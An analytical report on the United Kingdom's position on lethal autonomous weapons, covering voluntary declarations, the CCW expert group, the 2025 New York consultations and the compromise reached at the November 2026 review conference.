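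La France insoumise, a French opposition party, quoted the core pledge in an amendment. Signatories promise never to let an autonomous weapon make a life-or-death decision if it operates "completely" outside human control and a chain of command. This is narrower than the promise never to use LAWS that the party presented it as, because a weapon that people supervise, or confine to a set area and time, is not completely outside their control. British policy already rules out what the pledge rules out, so if the UK had a reason for staying away, it was probably not the pledge itself.

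### Do these declarations help or hinder a treaty?

When the United States unveiled its declaration in 2023, an official of Stop Killer Robots called it "the most backwards position seen from any state, in years" and an attempt to undermine efforts towards a treaty. Critics feared that governments would answer demands for binding rules by pointing to a voluntary code. The Secretary-General's 2025 report records a related view that initiatives outside the UN could fragment the discussion and undermine more inclusive efforts. The Red Cross has also not accepted declarations as a replacement for law. *UN and Red Cross call for urgent rules on autonomous weapons* (The Irish Times, 2026) reports that its president, Mirjana Spoljaric, was still calling for a legally binding instrument in August 2026.

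The strongest version of this criticism does not hold for other endorsers, because endorsing a voluntary text has not stopped some other governments from wanting more. Of the 42 states that declared themselves ready to negotiate in September 2025, 18 were on the State Department's November 2023 list of endorsers, and 22 have endorsed Pathways to Action. Austria leads the General Assembly resolutions on LAWS and was also due to chair or co-chair one of the US-led declaration's working groups. Germany has endorsed both the declaration and REAIM, and the Lieber Institute's *Unity in Principle, Variation in Practice* notes that Germany regards meaningful human control as a requirement of existing law.

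The UK endorsed the same texts but was not among the 42. It had rejected a new treaty by 2021, before any of these texts existed, so they cannot be the original reason for its opposition. When the Lords committee called for an international instrument on LAWS, ministers repeated their case for existing law and the GGE. They cited REAIM in response to a separate recommendation about leading on standards. The declarations may still make the UK's position easier to defend, since ministers can cite them when critics accuse the government of inaction. This milder criticism is plausible but hard to test.

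Supporters mostly argue that declarations are quick and can bring in states that would not sign a treaty. CNAS's *The Next Step in Military AI Multilateralism* (2024) accepts that the US-led declaration is neither a treaty nor a detailed framework, but sees it as a blueprint for a growing consensus. Lawfare notes that its endorsers come from all five of the UN's regional groups. The declaration did gain support quickly, with 54 states endorsing it in thirteen months, while the GGE had been meeting since 2017 without agreeing on even a definition.

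These texts set norms among only some of the states that build autonomous weapons. The November 2023 list included France, South Korea, Türkiye, the UK and the United States, but not China, India, Israel or Russia. China joined the 2023 Call to Action, which committed it to very little, but declined to endorse the more detailed text in 2026.

### Evidence of implementation

The best evidence that the UK has acted on these commitments is *Dependable AI* (JSP 936), a Ministry of Defence rulebook. In February 2024 the government told the Lords that it would shortly publish the rulebook to set out who is accountable for military AI and what they must do. In October 2025 a Labour defence minister cited it in a parliamentary answer as the framework for developing and deploying AI in defence (Pollard, *Defence*, 2025).

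The UK would very likely have produced a rulebook without the declarations. In September 2022, five months before the summit in The Hague, a minister told Parliament that officials were working out how to deliver the new policy on military AI, according to a written answer from the UK Ministry of Defence.

The UK's record on openness is mixed. The Lords committee said in December 2023 that it had not yet found transparency to be central to the ministry's approach, despite the government's claim that it was. Ministers accepted that they had more to do and promised to publish the minutes of their AI ethics panel, which had met six times. They also said it was extremely difficult to give a figure for total spending on military AI, because the cost of AI is usually part of a larger programme. None of the declarations obliges the UK to report progress to the other endorsers, so there is no common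 standard for judging its progress.

Declarations might make more difference in countries that had no policy of their own. Horowitz and Kahn, who want the REAIM process to continue, offer little evidence that this has happened. Three years after the first summit, they found states deploying military AI under "a patchwork of haphazard policies—if any".

The American record also shows how easily a government can lose interest in non-binding commitments. The United States wrote the 2023 declaration and recruited its endorsers, then voted against the 2025 Assembly resolution on military AI and, two months later, did not endorse Pathways to Action, the A Coruña document. Because the declaration is not a treaty, the United States did not have to withdraw from it first. The UK has been steadier. A Conservative government endorsed both 2023 texts, and its Labour successor endorsed the Seoul and A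 Coruña documents.

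## What has the UK said in New York, and did the Labour government change course?

The Labour government that took office in July 2024 has kept the Conservative policy on LAWS in almost every respect. It still wants states to address LAWS in Geneva, by consensus, and in 2025 it did not join the governments that declared themselves ready to negotiate. The change is mostly in tone. Conservative ministers argued openly that a treaty was unnecessary, whereas Labour ministers have tended to answer questions by describing the work of the Group of Governmental Experts (GGE).

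### The New York consultations of May 2025

On 12 and 13 May 2025 the UN held its first meeting in New York specifically about autonomous weapons, according to Stop Killer Robots' *Dynamic UNGA meeting demonstrates a clear need*. Under General Assembly resolution 79/62, quoted on the meeting page of UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, delegates were to discuss the Secretary-General's report on LAWS in a way that supported the GGE's mandate, and to take up proposals and issues that the GGE had not yet discussed in detail. Campaigners, scientists, companies and the Red Cross could take part alongside governments.

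Human Rights Watch reported in *UN: Start Talks on Treaty to Ban ‘Killer Robots’* (2025) that officials from 96 countries attended, including at least two dozen countries outside the CCW. Those countries can attend the Geneva talks only as observers. Separate sessions covered law, humanitarian concerns, security, technology and ethics. In *It’s Time to Write the Rules on AWS Before Algorithms Write Them*, an editorial for the campaign group Reaching Critical Will, Acheson (2025) welcomed the emphasis on human rights as an addition to the GGE's discussions of IHL. Delegates discussed how police and border forces might use such weapons and whether biased algorithms would single people out by race or gender. Acheson reports that most participants wanted a binding treaty, while a few delegations argued that "faithful implementation" of IHL would be enough.

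The UK took part in the 2025 informal consultations through a joint statement by 21 countries, which an Australian diplomat read out. The UK helped lead the statement, according to Article 36's *UK stays mute as France, Germany and 40 more states agree*. Reaching Critical Will's *Statements to the 2025 Informal Consultations on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* does not list the UK as a national speaker.

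Most of *Informal Consultations on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025), published by the Australian Mission to the United Nations, concerns which forum states should use for talks. The 21 governments called the GGE the "best chance" of an outcome that every state could accept, and warned that a process outside it "would take us backwards rather than forwards". They described the New York meeting as an opportunity to tell other UN members about the GGE's work and invite them to join the CCW. The Assembly had set a broader purpose, which included issues the GGE had not covered.

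The governments said less about the weapons themselves. They credited the GGE with building a shared understanding that IHL applies to all weapons, that humans must retain responsibility for decisions to use them, and that someone must be accountable. "Human responsibility" is a weaker phrase than "meaningful human control", which the UK used in its 2024 submission, because a commander can be responsible for a weapon that nobody controls after launch. But a joint text by 21 governments has to be acceptable to the most cautious of them, so the weaker wording is poor evidence that British policy changed. The 21 took no position on a binding instrument.

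The 21 governments plainly did not want a second track of talks to grow out of the meeting, but Article 36 went a little too far in arguing that their real aim was to stop states from discussing the issue away from Geneva. They attended the meeting and welcomed the sponsors' assurance that it would support the GGE. However, none of them is listed as a speaker for the five thematic sessions, although Canada, Germany, South Korea and Sweden also spoke for themselves earlier in the meeting. The next Assembly resolution on LAWS scheduled no further talks in New York.

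We have not confirmed what the UK said in the separate 2026 exchange on military AI under resolution 80/58, or what it submitted in writing on that subject.

### The Conservative baseline

In its December 2023 report, *Proceed with Caution*, the House of Lords committee on AI in weapon systems urged faster work towards an effective international instrument. It did not insist on a treaty and accepted that the result might be non-binding measures to clarify how existing law applies. This was roughly what the government already wanted.

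Ministers nevertheless conceded little in their February 2024 reply, so the UK's 2021 position on a treaty was still policy a few months before the Conservatives lost office.

### What Labour ministers have said about a treaty

The GGE's 2023 mandate, which Labour ministers inherited, leaves open the nature of the instrument, so a government can support the work enthusiastically without saying whether it should result in a treaty. A minister relied on the mandate in an October 2024 answer that Article 36 quotes, and Stephen Doughty, a Foreign Office minister, did the same in a parliamentary answer on 13 November 2025.

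| Date | Government | Speaker | Words used |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2021 | Conservative | Minister in the House of Lords | "unconvinced by the calls for a further binding instrument" |
| October 2024 | Labour | Minister, in a parliamentary answer | "working constructively and proactively to fulfil that mandate through that process" |
| May 2025 | Labour | 21 governments, including the UK | "best chance to develop an outcome on LAWS" |
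| November 2025 | Labour | Stephen Doughty | "encourage agreement on appropriate norms and standards" |
| September 2026 | Labour | UK delegate in Geneva | "a new mandate that builds on the results" |

The 2021 minister gave an opinion about a treaty, while the later speakers mostly described a process. This difference is weak evidence of a change in policy, because none of the Labour statements in the table withdraws the earlier opinion, and the new vocabulary comes from a CCW mandate that states agreed while the Conservatives were in power. Doughty came closest to expressing a preference when he favoured "norms and standards", which the Ministry of Defence had asked for in 2022. He also defended the CCW as inclusive, expert and consensus-based, qualities he said would give its conclusions "the most meaningful impact".

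Defence policy gave ministers no obvious reason to change position. The Strategic Defence Review of June 2025 called for much wider use of AI and autonomy in the armed forces, and the government promised more than £1 billion for a "digital targeting web" to connect sensors, commanders and weapons. Both are compatible with a treaty that permits autonomous weapons under human control. But a government buying more autonomy has more to lose from a badly drawn definition of these weapons, which the Conservatives already worried about.

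In May 2025, the UK joined France and Germany in supporting the joint statement in New York. That September, France and Germany were among the 42 states that declared the GGE chair's draft a sufficient basis for negotiations, but the UK was not. A preference for Geneva cannot explain its absence, because the 42 states proposed to negotiate "within the CCW", as Automated Decision Research records. Nor did the UK think the talks were going badly. In a working paper that November, the United Kingdom (2025) called the GGE's discussions on LAWS "constructive and detailed".

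One defence of the British choice is that the GGE still had a year of its mandate left, and declaring the text ready might have provoked the states least willing to accept it. It is unconfirmed whether this was the government's reasoning, and the argument stopped applying in September 2026, when the GGE finished its work.

### The approach to the November 2026 conference

The GGE adopted its report by consensus on 4 September 2026. Its chair, Robert in den Bosch of the Netherlands, told a preparatory meeting the following week that the agreed elements included a description of LAWS, a requirement for human judgement and control, measures to reduce risk, and provisions on accountability.

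The United Nations' machine-made transcript of that meeting, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, records what delegates wanted from the November conference. Russia wanted the GGE to "remain a forum for discussions" and saw no convincing argument for new restrictions. Austria replied that "another deliberative mandate" would solve nothing, and asked for negotiations on a protocol. The UK delegate, who spoke between them, "warmly" welcomed the report and looked forward to a new mandate, but did not mention negotiations, a protocol or a treaty.

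The delegate did attach conditions, saying that the way forward should "command broad support", preserve the consensus of the previous week and allow progress within the CCW. Russia had just explained what it would accept, so if preserving consensus was essential, Russia's limit on the new mandate applied to every state. The UK did not endorse Russia's view of the law on this occasion, and nothing in its statement would have prevented it from accepting negotiations that Russia also accepted. The Foreign Secretary had also changed in mid-2026, and the statement gives no sign that this altered the policy.

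In October, seven treaty supporters (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) proposed 25 days of negotiations during 2027, ending with a draft protocol, according to Løvold's *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks* (2026). On 22 October, a group of 50 states led by Ireland called for a strict negotiating mandate. The UK did not join them, according to Bot Mutiny's *Russia and US Seek to Block Binding Rules on Autonomous Weapons* (2026), which summarises a Guardian article.

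A week later the First Committee voted on the 2026 resolution, in which the Assembly would call on the CCW to "advance to negotiations on an instrument". The vote was 163 in favour and 5 against, with 9 abstentions, according to Løvold (2026), in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*. Belarus, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States voted against. The UK therefore did not vote against the resolution, but whether it voted in favour, abstained or missed the vote is unconfirmed.

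Ministers were under no obvious public pressure to resist a treaty. Løvold cites a survey from that month in which 94 per cent of British respondents supported a treaty to control the use of AI weapons. The survey came from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for such a treaty, and it is easy to agree with a general idea in a poll. Even so, the figure makes it hard to argue that voters opposed a treaty.

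Another Guardian report listed the UK among the states resisting a binding law, but also described European and NATO states as open to a protocol. Both descriptions can be true if the second applies to many of those states but not all. France, Germany and Italy, all NATO members, were among the 50 states. The UK had separated itself from its main European allies, and its delegate's caution in September is consistent with resistance to a binding law.

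"Resisting" could still mean that a government declined to support a protocol in principle, or that it accepted one but thought 25 days far too short to write it. Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador due to chair the relevant committee at the conference, proposed a slower timetable, with 15 days of negotiations in each of 2027 and 2028. UK support for his proposal would have shown that its objection was mainly to the pace, but whether the UK supported it is unconfirmed.

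### What happened at the conference

The conference opened on 16 November with Russia blocking the agenda. A clear majority backed the proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028, according to Løvold, who writes for the advocacy group Lex International. Over the final day and night, supporters of a treaty kept weakening the proposal to win over Russia and the United States. The proposed protocol became an instrument with "binding and non-binding elements". By about two in the morning, the draft text was to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument", with no decision on whether it would be binding. Russia rejected even that, reportedly because its delegation had no instructions to agree to any negotiations. States finally settled on the word "elaborate" instead of "negotiate".

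The UK joined that consensus, as did every other state. Because the text was adopted without a vote, there is no tally to show which states wanted a stronger text and which preferred a weaker one. Any position the UK took in the closed meetings that week is unconfirmed.

### The argument over consensus

The GGE's report of September 2026 is the best evidence for the government's view that the major military powers must take part in the talks. After years without an agreed description of the weapons, Russia, China and the United States accepted one, along with a requirement for human judgement and control. A majority vote in New York could have produced a stronger text, but Russia and the United States would not have agreed to it.

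Austria told the preparatory meeting that, before that agreement was reached, a few delegations had forced fundamental changes at the last minute and removed important paragraphs. The agreement committed Russia to very little, and days later the Russian delegate denied that any new restrictions were needed.

Critics have complained for years that the CCW's consensus rule effectively gives every state a veto. After the 2021 review conference, the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots accused a minority including Russia and the United States of holding the majority "hostage". In New York in May 2025, Brazil complained that states were behaving as if they had a veto over agendas as well as substance. Russia's conduct at the start of the 2026 review conference supported Brazil's complaint. The CCW has not produced a new protocol since 2003.

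Defenders of the November compromise said it kept the process alive. NPR's *Killer robots* (2026) reports that negotiators insisted it was better than nothing, and the Associated Press quotes Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, calling it a "significant achievement". It may have been, given where Russia started, but the majority made nearly all the concessions and has so far kept Russia in the talks by accepting its terms. The next two years of work will end in another decision by consensus.

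The government also worries that a treaty would restrain the UK while its adversaries ignored it. In its contribution to the Assembly's *Thematic Debate on Conventional Weapons* in October 2025, the UK pointed out that Russia has stayed out of most humanitarian disarmament treaties. Governments near Russia take this worry seriously. In 2025, Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland gave notice that they were leaving the treaty banning anti-personnel mines, and all five had joined the UK's statement in New York that May.

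The weight of this concern depends on what a treaty would prohibit. The UK already refuses to use weapons without context-appropriate human involvement, so a ban on those alone would not further limit its armed forces, whatever Russia did. An adversary could also ignore the voluntary norms that the UK prefers, and with fewer consequences. The concern is stronger against the wider ban that the Red Cross and campaigners want, which would cover any autonomous weapon that targets people, including some that the UK might regard as lawful and useful. The UK could press for the narrower ban in negotiations, but it would first have to agree to hold them.
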